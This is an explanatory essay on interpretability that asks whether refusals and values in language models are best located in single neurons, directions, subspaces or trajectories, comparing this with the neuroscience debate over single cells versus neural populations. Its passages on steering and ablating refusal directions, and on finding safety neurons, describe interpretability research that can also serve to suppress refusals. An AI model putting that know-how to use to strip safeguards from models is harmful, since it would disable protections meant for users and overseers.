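# Which unit of analysis best locates values and refusals in neural networks

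## Neurons, directions, subspaces and trajectories in a language model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute with long lists of numbers called activations. Training determines how these numbers behave, but no one assigns them meanings. Researchers looking for a trait or behaviour in them must therefore choose a unit of analysis, the kind of internal object their method measures or changes.

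When a chatbot declines to help a user break into a neighbour's email account, the refusal might correspond to one number that went up inside the model, to a pattern across thousands of numbers, or to the path that the activations took while the model processed the request and began its reply. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a similar case and gives a reason to care which it is. A refusal that depends on a concept of toxicity is likely to carry over to new requests, while one that depends on a surface cue, such as the mention of particular demographic groups, is much less likely to. The reply alone may look the same either way. Neuroscientists have had a closely related debate for decades over whether the basic unit of computation is the single nerve cell or, as the population doctrine holds, the population of cells.

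Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They object that people tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method happened to return promising results. The advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because each unit has its own tools, and a search may fail because of the tool even if the unit is right.

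### How a transformer builds its activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. At each token there is one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the stream after layer ℓ is

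h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Nothing overwrites the stream. Its value at any layer is the original token vector plus the sum of everything that the attention and MLP blocks have written so far. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block reads it, a step that the formula leaves out.)

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads. A head compares a "query" vector computed at one token with "key" vectors computed at the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of "value" vectors to the stream. By this route the vector at the end of a request can come to carry information about a word near its beginning. (These "values" have nothing to do with moral ones.)

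The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

The matrix W₁ maps the stream into a hidden layer, usually a much wider one. The function σ then acts on each hidden coordinate separately. The original transformer used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Finally, W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined models whose MLP blocks held about two thirds of the parameters.

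After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. It appends one token and repeats the process. So even a one-line refusal takes many passes through the network, each with its own activations at every layer.

### Neurons and directions

A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer after σ is applied. Its activation is a single number. Mueller and colleagues also use the word for a coordinate of any activation vector, but the hidden layer's coordinates have a special status, which a two-dimensional example can show.

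Let the activation be (3, 1). Reading the first coordinate gives 3. A direction is a line through the space, and the standard way to describe it is by a vector r of length one along that line, for example r = (1, 1)/√2. The strength of the activation along r is its projection, the dot product r · h:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/√2 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83.

Subtracting the vector 2.83r = (2, 2) removes that component and leaves (1, −1), whose projection onto r is zero.

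If we now rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the first axis runs along r, the activation does not move, but its coordinates become (2.83, −1.41) and those of r become (1, 0). The projection is 2.83 × 1 − 1.41 × 0 = 2.83, as before. Unlike the first coordinate, the projection onto a given line stays the same however the axes are rotated.

In the MLP's hidden layer, the architecture singles out a set of axes, called a privileged basis, because the result of ReLU depends on the axes in which it is applied. ReLU leaves the point (3, 1) unchanged, since both numbers are positive. In rotated axes, the same point has coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and ReLU sets the second to zero, which gives (2, 2) in the original axes. Gurnee and colleagues conclude only that single neurons are more likely to be independently meaningful in a layer with a privileged basis. A neuron may still have several meanings,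 because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

The residual stream is different because every block reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. If one rotates the whole stream and applies the matching rotation to all those matrices, the model computes the same function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters. Random rotations changed the model's prediction error far less than changing the random seed in training does. The model used a normalisation step that treats all axes alike. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, makes the same point about RMSNorm, a common normalisation in modern transformers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change.

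But trained models do not fit this argument, because some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the small model of Elhage and colleagues, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. If features lay at random angles to the axes, large values would spread over many coordinates. The team ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They then trained a model in which a fixed random rotation separated the axes of the stream from the axes in which the layers computed. It learned equally well, and the heavy outliers appeared only in the axes of the layers. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately and so treats the axes as special. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged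 basis in transformer* explains how this differs from plain gradient descent, which produces the same model if the network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. This is not true of Adam. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still gives this explanation for the outliers.

The claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is therefore about the architecture. Some coordinates of the stream may well stand out in a trained model, but the model could compute the same function if they didn't.

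Neurons are also easier to search exhaustively than directions. A model has a finite number of neurons, so a researcher can test them one by one, though testing every subset of n neurons would take 2ⁿ trials. There are infinitely many directions. As Mueller and colleagues note, finding a useful one generally requires labelled data or an additional trained component, and the researcher adds the weights that define it, which are not part of the original model.

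### Subspaces, cones, manifolds and trajectories

Projecting an activation onto one direction yields one number. If a property takes two or more numbers to describe, the natural unit is a subspace, which consists of all weighted sums of several directions. For perpendicular directions r₁ to rₖ of length one, the component of an activation h in the subspace is the sum of its components along each direction, (r₁ · h)r₁ + … + (rₖ · h)rₖ. A set of neurons also spans a subspace of the hidden layer, aligned with the layer's axes.

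A concept cone is more restrictive than a subspace. It contains only the non-negative combinations of its directions, all of which must affect the same behaviour. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the entire plane, but their cone is just the upper right quarter, so (−1, 2) lies in the subspace but outside the cone. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole cones of directions can mediate refusal. A cone, unlike a subspace, can include a direction without its opposite, which is useful because steering backwards along a direction need not have the same effect as steering forwards.

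Describing a representation as a direction or subspace also assumes that it is flat. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, on which activity stays. Mueller and colleagues mention the well-known example of the days of the week, which language models represent around a circle. On a circle of radius one, the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. A researcher who moves activity in a straight line from one day to another will therefore pass through states that the model may never produce on its own.

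Neurons, directions, subspaces and manifolds all describe where an activation is. A trajectory also describes the order in which activations occur, over layers, tokens or the turns of a conversation. Suppose one run passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both runs visit the same states and have the same average, so any method that pools the states gives the same result for both. Researchers therefore need the trajectory to detect whether the order affects the reply.

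The simpler of these units are special cases of the richer ones. A neuron is a direction along an axis of the hidden layer, and a direction is a one-dimensional subspace. A subspace containing a given direction can therefore always fit the data at least as well as the direction, so better fit alone is a poor argument for the larger unit. The additional dimensions have to explain something that the single direction missed.

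### Reading a unit and changing it

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the activations. For example, they might train a probe to tell French sentences from English ones. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about which language a sentence is in.

The difference-in-means method finds a direction without a classifier. The researcher averages the activations over one set of inputs and subtracts the average over a contrasting set. With group means of (4, 2) and (1, −1), the difference is (3, 3). Scaled to length one, this is the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the example above. The quality of the direction depends on how the two sets differ. If the French sentences are all about food and the contrasting sentences are not, the direction will mix language with food.

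A sparse autoencoder is a separate model, trained without labels, that approximates an activation as h ≈ Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z gives the activity of each entry. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity in z, so only a few entries, or latents, are active at a time. A person or another model then has to work out what each latent responds to.

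Other tools change a unit to see what depends on it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation removes the component along it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) writes both operations in their usual form. With r of length one, they are

steering: h + αr

ablation: h − (r · h)r.

For h = (3, 1) and α = 2, steering gives about (4.41, 2.41) and raises the projection from 2.83 to 4.83. Ablation gives (1, −1), as before. To ablate a single neuron, researchers commonly set its activation to zero or to its average. Zeroing the first coordinate of (3, 1) gives (0, 1), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged, whereas ablating the diagonal direction changed both. Experiments on a neuron and on a direction can therefore give different results even when the neuron and the direction overlap heavily.

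Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another. Mueller and colleagues express the result of such interventions as an indirect effect, which is some measure of the output in the normal run minus the same measure after the researcher replaces the unit's value. If a model would decline a request with probability 0.9 normally and 0.3 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 0.6. The same unit's indirect effect can vary greatly depending on the value patched in.

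Reading a model's activations and changing them answer different questions, and researchers often confuse the two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate the difference in *Position*. If a probe at some layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer does not necessarily compute refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations under the probe and the reply. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence of a causal effect under the conditions of the test, but it does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. It is harder still to show that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it wrongly answered.

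Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This is a sensible standard, and a probe alone cannot meet it because it tests only prediction.

### What counts as a refusal, and what counts as a value

A refusal is an act, so a human or model judge can score a single reply 1 if the assistant declined and 0 if it complied. The refusal rate is the average score over many prompts. Some replies are harder to score, such as one that apologises and then helps anyway, but a written rule can settle most of these cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 kinds, including those made on safety grounds, for lack of a capability, or because the request leaves too much unspecified, so a study that pools them measures something different from a study of safety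 refusals alone.

Values are harder to define. Of the papers surveyed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), 79% neither defined nor described the term, although 90% treated values as measurable. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a workable definition in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They treat a value as a function that takes a scenario with two possible actions and returns the action to choose. To measure a model's adherence to a value, they place the model in scenarios where that value and another recommend different actions, have a language model score its choices, and average the scores. Starting from 66 values in Anthropic's published constitution for its models, they generated conflicts for 2,029 pairs of values and kept 11,188 scenarios after filtering, about 340 involving each value.

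So many scenarios are needed because a single choice fits too many explanations. An assistant that declines to write a fake product review may be acting on honesty, on respect for the law, or on a habit of avoiding the word "fake". We can tell these apart only by looking at its choices elsewhere, especially where honesty has a drawback. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, defining a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences across diverse contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models to describe those values as a distribution rather than a point. They justify this approach partly by showing that two models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the items on a subjective task when asked five times. The task was predicting emoji, which is a weak stand-in for a moral choice,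 but the result illustrates how little one sampled answer may reveal.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its text, so identifying one takes a single conversation rather than many situations. It uses a language model to label the values in each conversation. These labels are useful for studying how a chatbot comes across to its users, but the label "honesty" describes what was expressed in a conversation, not what the model would do under pressure. Asking the model directly does not solve this problem, since a model may endorse a value in the abstract and act otherwise. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) therefore first asks the model which values advice to a user should encourage, then separately examines the advice it writes.

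A value, then, is a disposition, which affects where one might find it. A refusal occurs in a particular run, so a researcher can compare the activations behind refused and answered prompts. Because the outcome has two states, a single direction may plausibly separate them. A value, by contrast, calls for different acts in different scenarios. Honesty, for example, may mean admitting a mistake in one and withholding a flattering falsehood in another. Averaging over scenarios keeps what their activations have in common and discards what depends on the situation. If the model carries a compact signal for honesty that later layers combine with the details of the case, the average may capture it and one direction could suffice. If the value consists largely in how honesty gives way to kindness or loyalty as circumstances change, a single direction is unlikely to be enough, since it gives only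 one number per activation, and a subspace or a trajectory is the better guess.

A disposition persists in the weights between runs, but activations exist only while the model is running, so a unit in activation space can at most show a value at work on a given occasion. The claim that such a unit locates the value itself needs evidence that the unit also predicts and influences the model's choices in scenarios of a different kind from those in which it was found.

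## The dispute in neuroscience between single neurons and populations

Neuroscientists were arguing about the right unit of analysis before anyone could record from a single nerve cell. In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi and other "reticular" theorists believed the nervous system was one continuous network. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, using a stain Golgi had invented, saw gaps between the cells and concluded that they were separate units. Electron microscopy confirmed the gaps in the 1950s.

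### The single-neuron doctrine

The doctrine that grew out of Cajal's anatomy goes well beyond it. In *Neuron doctrine*, Hardcastle (2017) describes it as the view that neurons are the fundamental units of the nervous system, that each has very specific connections, and that understanding their activity is enough to understand the brain. *Neurobiological reduction* distinguishes a trivial version of the doctrine, in which neurons implement the mind but psychology keeps its own explanations, from a radical one, in which the properties of neurons explain the psychology. The gaps Cajal described between neurons are compatible with both versions.

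Support for something closer to the radical version came from electrodes fine enough to record one cell at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing images to an animal when they found, largely by accident, a cell in the visual cortex that fired only for a line at a particular angle. *The Foundations of Cognition*, a University of Basel page, describes the line as a bar of light tilted to 11 o'clock and moving up and to the right. Over many experiments, Hubel and Wiesel mapped a hierarchy of such cells. It became natural to define a neuron's function by its receptive field, the feature that activates it. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, it also became natural to assume that any population divides into groups of cells, each specialised for a different variable.

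Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), turned this way of working into a theory of perception. He stated it as five "dogmas", which he described as speculative:

1. To understand nervous function, one has to look at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on how these are organised. Coarser and finer levels are both wrong.
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
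3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the stimulation.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number. Each stands for a pattern of events about as complex as a word can name.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

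Barlow's fourth dogma holds that a perception involves several cells at once, much as a sentence involves several words, so he was not proposing one cell for each thing a person can perceive. The fifth holds that a higher firing rate corresponds to greater certainty that a feature is present. A cell that fires hard for a faint but unmistakable smile would fit it, while a cell whose firing tracks the width of the smile would not.

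### Concept cells

The best-known evidence for cells like those in the fourth dogma came from people with epilepsy. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures made a cell respond, then showed the patient three to eight different pictures of what each one depicted.

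They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were "multi-units", signals that mix several neighbouring cells. A response counted only if it exceeded the unit's average background activity by five standard deviations. By this test, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Of these units, 51 had an invariant response, meaning that the unit's firing separated the pictures of one subject from all other pictures better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures from the rest.

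One cell in a patient's hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and barely for most other pictures. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a multi-unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". A face and a printed name share no visual features, so these responses must reflect something more abstract.

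Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object, so these recordings do not show that each concept has its own cell. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also took the speed with which they found effective pictures as a sign that a cell might respond to more than one thing. Suppose that a person knows 10,000 people and things, and that each cell responds to exactly one of them. With 94 pictures, about three of the 343 single cells (343 × 94/10,000) should have responded, but 64 did. The 10,000 is only a guess, and the team chose some pictures after interviewing the patient, which would raise the number of responses, but a twentyfold gap suggests that most of these cells respond to many things. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018) later reported cells in the same region that responded to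 several stimuli, which in most cases the person associated with one another.

The study also doesn't show what the cells do, because nobody switched off the Jennifer Aniston cell to see whether the patient still recognised her. Patients who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images, so the cells may matter more for remembering people than for seeing them. In *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, Quian Quiroga likewise emphasises their role in forming memories. He compares them with earlier hypothetical cells, including William James's "pontifical" cells and the "grandmother" cell, which would respond only to one's grandmother.

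### The population vector

The opposing view is old too. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, trace it to Donald Hebb, who argued in 1949 that the unit of computation is an assembly of connected cells, and to the population vectors that Apostolos Georgopoulos introduced in the 1980s. Georgopoulos's team trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others arranged around it in three dimensions, and recorded from the motor cortex. The cells there were nothing like Hubel and Wiesel's fussy line detector. Of 282 cells, 224 followed a broad curve,

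d(M) = b + k cos θ,

where d(M) is the cell's firing rate during a movement in direction M, b is its baseline, k is the strength of its tuning, and θ is the angle between M and the cell's preferred direction C.

A single cell of this kind gives an ambiguous answer. Take a cell that prefers 90°, with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and k = 10, and consider only movements in a plane. A rate of 25 means that cos θ = 0.5, so the arm could be moving at 30° or at 150°. The population vector resolves the ambiguity by letting every cell vote for its own preferred direction, with a weight equal to its change from baseline:

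P(M) = Σ wᵢ(M) Cᵢ, where wᵢ(M) = dᵢ(M) − bᵢ.

Suppose four such cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the arm moves at 30°. Their rates are about 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15, which gives weights of 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. A negative weight adds to the opposite direction, so the sum is about (17.3, 10), which points at exactly 30°. In the experiment, the movement generally fell within the 95% confidence cone around the population vector.

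The formula needs evenly spread preferred directions. With a second cell at 0°, the sum becomes (26, 10) and points at 21°. More importantly, this is still a theory about single cells, since each contributes a fixed meaning and the population only adds them up. MacLean and Hatsopoulos, in *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, therefore place the population vector at the single-neuron end of a spectrum. The other end has codes in which the relations between cells carry information. The paper compares these codes to decimal numbers, since "12" depends on the meanings of "1" and "2" but is not their sum. In one of its examples, monkeys made two-part movements. When a monkey planned both parts in advance, the firing of pairs of motor cortex cells became more correlated than when it planned them one at a time. The changes in the cells' rates were the same in both cases, so the average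 rate of each cell would not have revealed the difference.

Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, draw on work on correlated variability, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial neural networks. They see a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation "in many brain regions". Because this claim doesn't cover all regions, single cells may be the better unit in some.

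### Five concepts for describing a population

According to Ebitz and Hayden, the population view has acquired a shared set of concepts and methods since Hebb's time. They organise it around five concepts, most of which closely resemble units that researchers look for in language models.

The *state space* has one axis for each neuron, so the activity of the whole population at one moment is a single point. This suggests measurements that would seem odd to someone studying tuned cells, such as the direction and length of the vector from the origin to that point. In the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, the direction indicates which object an animal is seeing, and the length predicts how well the animal will remember it later. To find the link between length and memory, researchers had to pool cells regardless of which objects each cell responded to most strongly.

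The *manifold* is the part of the space that neural activity occupies. The activity of different neurons tends to rise and fall together, so the manifold often has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, though researchers dispute how much of this is due to simple laboratory tasks. Ebitz and Hayden also point out that the word can mean either all the states a brain could produce or only those recorded from some neurons during one task.

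A *coding dimension* is a direction along which activity varies with some information, such as whether an animal is attending to the left or the right. Researchers find it by training, in effect, a probe. Cells with no measurable tuning of their own can contribute to it. In the visual area V4, the projection of a single trial's activity onto an attention dimension predicted how quickly and accurately an animal would notice a subtle change.

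Neuroscientists usually identify a *subspace* by the information it carries or the function it serves. In one experiment, animals chose between options that differed in colour and shape, and the researchers found a separate subspace for each attribute. When the animals followed a simple rule such as "choose blue things", the information in the shape subspace fell sharply. A "nullspace" contains the dimensions that do not affect a given function. For example, activity in a motor nullspace can change without causing any muscle to move.

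*Dynamics* are the forces that determine where activity goes next. Ebitz and Hayden compare the state to a ball rolling over a landscape. The trajectory is the ball's path and the dynamics are the landscape, whose valleys, or attractors, draw in nearby states. If making a decision means settling into one of two attractors, perturbing the activity early should have more effect than perturbing it late. Researchers found this pattern when they perturbed decision-making regions in rodents.

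### Explaining by connections and explaining by states

Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of dots and looks left or right to report which way they are drifting. A Sherringtonian explanation follows the signal from cell to cell, and is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by circuits of connected neurons. Cells in one visual area respond to motion in particular directions and send signals to cells in another area, which add up the evidence until they reach a threshold and trigger the eye movement. A Hopfieldian explanation, named after the physicist John Hopfield, says that the state of a population moves along an axis of evidence until it settles in one of two regions, one for each choice. Which cells carry the state, and how they are wired, matters only when one asks why the state moves as it does.

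David Barack and John Krakauer, who drew the contrast in these terms in 2021, later took part in a 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The contrast does not quite match the one between single neurons and populations, because Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree about what an explanation of thought should mention first. A Sherringtonian can accept that thousands of cells take part in a decision, provided each has its own role in the circuit, and a Hopfieldian can accept that the states exist only because cells fire.

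Hopfieldians argue that circuits cannot account for the variety of meanings. The same wave of the arm may be a call for help or a greeting. If each meaning needed its own pathway, the brain would need an enormous number of them, whereas one population of neurons can take on a great many states. Their opponents can point to grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, and to the brain's intricate and specific wiring, which would be surprising if wiring were secondary. *Cellular computation and cognition* goes further and argues that single cells compute and store far more than standard neural network models allow.

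On the Hopfieldian view, learning in the population shaped grid cells. That may be true, but one could say the same of any single-cell finding. Another supposed strength of the view is that one can also describe any circuit of connected cells as a state moving through a space, while the reverse may not hold. This has a similar problem, because a description that fits every system can't show, just by fitting, which kind of system one is looking at.

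### Reading, causing and explaining

Much of the dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish claims about where researchers can read information from claims about what causes behaviour and claims about which description best explains that behaviour.

The famous results on both sides come from reading neural activity without changing it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that one could tell from a very small number of cells which person a patient was looking at, and Georgopoulos's team could tell from 224 cells where an arm was going. Researchers can also decode the value of an option from many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden, who favour the population view, consider it just as likely that these signals are a by-product of making the choice as that other regions use them.

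Causal experiments are hard to credit to one side. Stimulating a few cortical cells, and sometimes only one, can change what a monkey or rodent does. This shows that single cells can make a difference, but the stimulation also moves the population's state along those cells' axes, so a Hopfieldian can describe it as a push in state space. A better test would use different cells to produce the same push along a given direction. Suppose behaviour depends only on the projection onto the direction (1, 1)/√2. Adding (2, 0) to the activity stimulates only the first cell and adding (0, 2) only the second, but both raise the projection by about 1.41, so they should have the same effect. If the effects differ, behaviour depends on something about the individual cells that the direction leaves out.

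Ebitz and Hayden answer the complaint that population results merely repackage what was known about single cells by asking whether anyone had predicted them. This is a good reason to use population descriptions in explanations, since they can be compact and suggest new experiments, but it isn't evidence that the brain computes with populations. Someone could consistently believe that a single cell reveals whom a patient is looking at, that recognition depends on thousands of cells, and that the best explanation of a recognition error is that the population's activity settled into the wrong stable state.

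### How far the comparison with language models goes

The main difference between studying brains and studying language models is how much researchers can measure and change. Ebitz and Hayden say that neuroscientists generally cannot measure dynamics directly, because they cannot resolve a network's wiring, its inputs or its cells' activation functions. Neuroscientists also record only a tiny sample of the neurons in a brain area, which may contain hundreds of millions. With a language model whose weights are available, researchers can record every activation, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again. The test with different cells and the same push is very difficult in an animal but takes a few lines of code in a model.

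One classic argument for studying populations mostly doesn't apply to language models. Cortical cells respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, as MacLean and Hatsopoulos stress, so averaging over cells helps to recover the signal. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging 100 cells cuts its standard deviation to a tenth. But a language model given the same tokens computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and chance normally enters only when the model picks the next token. So if information in a language model is spread over many neurons, protection against noise is probably not the reason. The cell that prefers 90°, however, would still be ambiguous even if it were perfectly reliable.

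Access to a model's internals does not make a Sherringtonian explanation easy, either. A model with 32 layers and 14,000 neurons per layer has 448,000 neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along some vector u, and each neuron in a later layer reads from the stream along some vector v. Leaving aside the rescaling between blocks, the direct connection between them has strength u · v. Researchers can calculate this strength exactly, but there are nearly 100 billion such pairs, not counting the routes that pass through attention.

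Recurrence also works differently in the cortex and in transformers. In the primary sensory areas of the cortex, only about 5% of a neuron's incoming connections bring signals up from earlier stages, according to MacLean and Hatsopoulos, and most of the rest come from nearby cells. Activity can therefore circulate and settle into an attractor. In a standard transformer, activity passes through the layers in one direction, and attention carries it to later tokens only at higher layers. A neuron can influence its own later activity only through the tokens that the model writes. Each layer also has its own weights, so the dynamics change from layer to layer. Attractors are a more natural comparison across tokens, because the model applies the same weights to each token.

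The word "neuron" transfers imperfectly to language models. A nerve cell is a physical object with a membrane and its own connections, regardless of the axes a researcher chooses for analysis. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent is the privileged basis of the MLP's hidden layers, so a single-neuron doctrine for language models has to be about those layers. Barlow's second dogma, that a stimulus is represented as completely as possible with the fewest active units, applies more widely than he could have intended. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to do almost exactly this, except that an autoencoder's units are not the model's own neurons.

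## The case for individual neurons

The strongest reason to study neurons is that the network computes with them, because the MLP's nonlinear function singles out their axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that common methods for comparing networks are unaffected by rotating these axes. Researchers justify this by arguing that the next layer's weights could undo any rotation, but they overlook the nonlinear function in between.

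Neurons are also easy to inspect. A neuron has one activation at each token, so a researcher can mark the tokens where the activation is high and look for what they have in common. The same method works for a direction, but unlike a neuron, a direction must first be fitted, and it reflects any flaws in the data or dictionary used to fit it.

These are good reasons to start with neurons, but they don't show that any neuron has a meaning. A network could apply ReLU to each neuron separately and still spread every concept evenly over thousands of neurons.

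### Testing whether the axes are arbitrary

Researchers test whether a network's own axes are special by comparing them with rotated ones. Suppose one neuron responds with 1 to a face and 0 to a house, and another does the reverse. The face is the point (1, 0) and the house is (0, 1), about 1.41 apart. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The distance is still 1.41, so any method that uses only distances gives the same result. But the first coordinate is now 0.71 for both pictures and no longer distinguishes them.

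If the axes defined by individual neurons were arbitrary, two separately trained networks should match no better along those axes than along rotated ones. Khosla and Williams matched the units of one image classifier to similar units in another, then gradually rotated one network's axes. The match got steadily worse, both when the networks differed only in their random starting weights and when they had different architectures or training images.

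Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, and between brain systems and artificial networks trained on the same sense. These axes had practical advantages, including requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring.

The nonlinearity may be why networks have privileged axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers, some to align with a reference network and others to avoid aligning with it. At every layer they tested, the aligned networks classified images more accurately. However, the study's measure of alignment reflects the geometry of the whole population of units as well as the tuning of single units, so the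 networks that avoided alignment may have lost useful geometry along with useful axes.

In language models, the preference for the original axes is consistent but small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used 627 sentences to compare a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of 12 others. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most similar coordinate in the other and measured the correlation between the two on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs. The models' axes also matched activity in the language areas of human brains better than rotated axes did, at 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. Each brain measurement covered a small volume containing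 a great many nerve cells, so the match reveals little about single cells.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It matched much better than the models' own axes, especially in comparisons between models, so they call the axes "partially canonical". The gap between the original axes and the best rotation is much smaller in sensory areas of the brain and in image networks.

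These coordinates belonged to the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on single axes. The models mostly learned the advantage of the original axes, which was close to zero before training and grew during it. One would expect a larger advantage in the hidden layers, but the experiment did not measure them. A neuron can carry more information about a concept than a random direction does and still respond to several other things, as many biological neurons do.

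### Explaining a behaviour with neurons

If neurons were poor units, an explanation built from them should need far more parts than one built from sparse autoencoder latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using a grammar task on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

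They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that can produce the behaviour while every other unit is held at its average activation. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference that remains under this condition. If the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the model with every unit at its average favours neither word, and the circuit alone favours "are" by 3.8 points, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. Setting only the circuit's units to their averages should eliminate the preference.

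About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so the neuron circuits were roughly as small as those built from latents. This count includes a neuron twice if it is used at two different tokens. The total is very small for a model with almost 460,000 neurons at each token.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers took the "neurons" from the output of the MLP block, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed them. Using neurons from the hidden layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

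Neurons account for the whole hidden activation h. An autoencoder only approximates h as Dz, its decoder matrix times its latents, and the remainder h − Dz can affect the reply though no latent describes it. Arora and colleagues add that latents can also have several meanings, which was the main complaint against neurons.

Still, choosing between two forms of a verb is far simpler than deciding whether to help someone, so the case for individual neurons needs separate evidence for refusals and values.

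### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for the neurons behind safe replies in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, three models of about seven billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained a copy further on human preferences for harmless replies, so the two versions differed only in their safety training.

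Next, they had the instruction-tuned version reply to prompts and ran both versions on the resulting text. For each neuron, they took the difference between its two activations at every token of the reply. The neuron's change score was the root mean square of these differences. For example, a neuron with activations of 1, 2 and 3 in one version and 1, 4 and 3 in the other would have a score of √(4/3), or about 1.15. They ranked all the neurons by this score.

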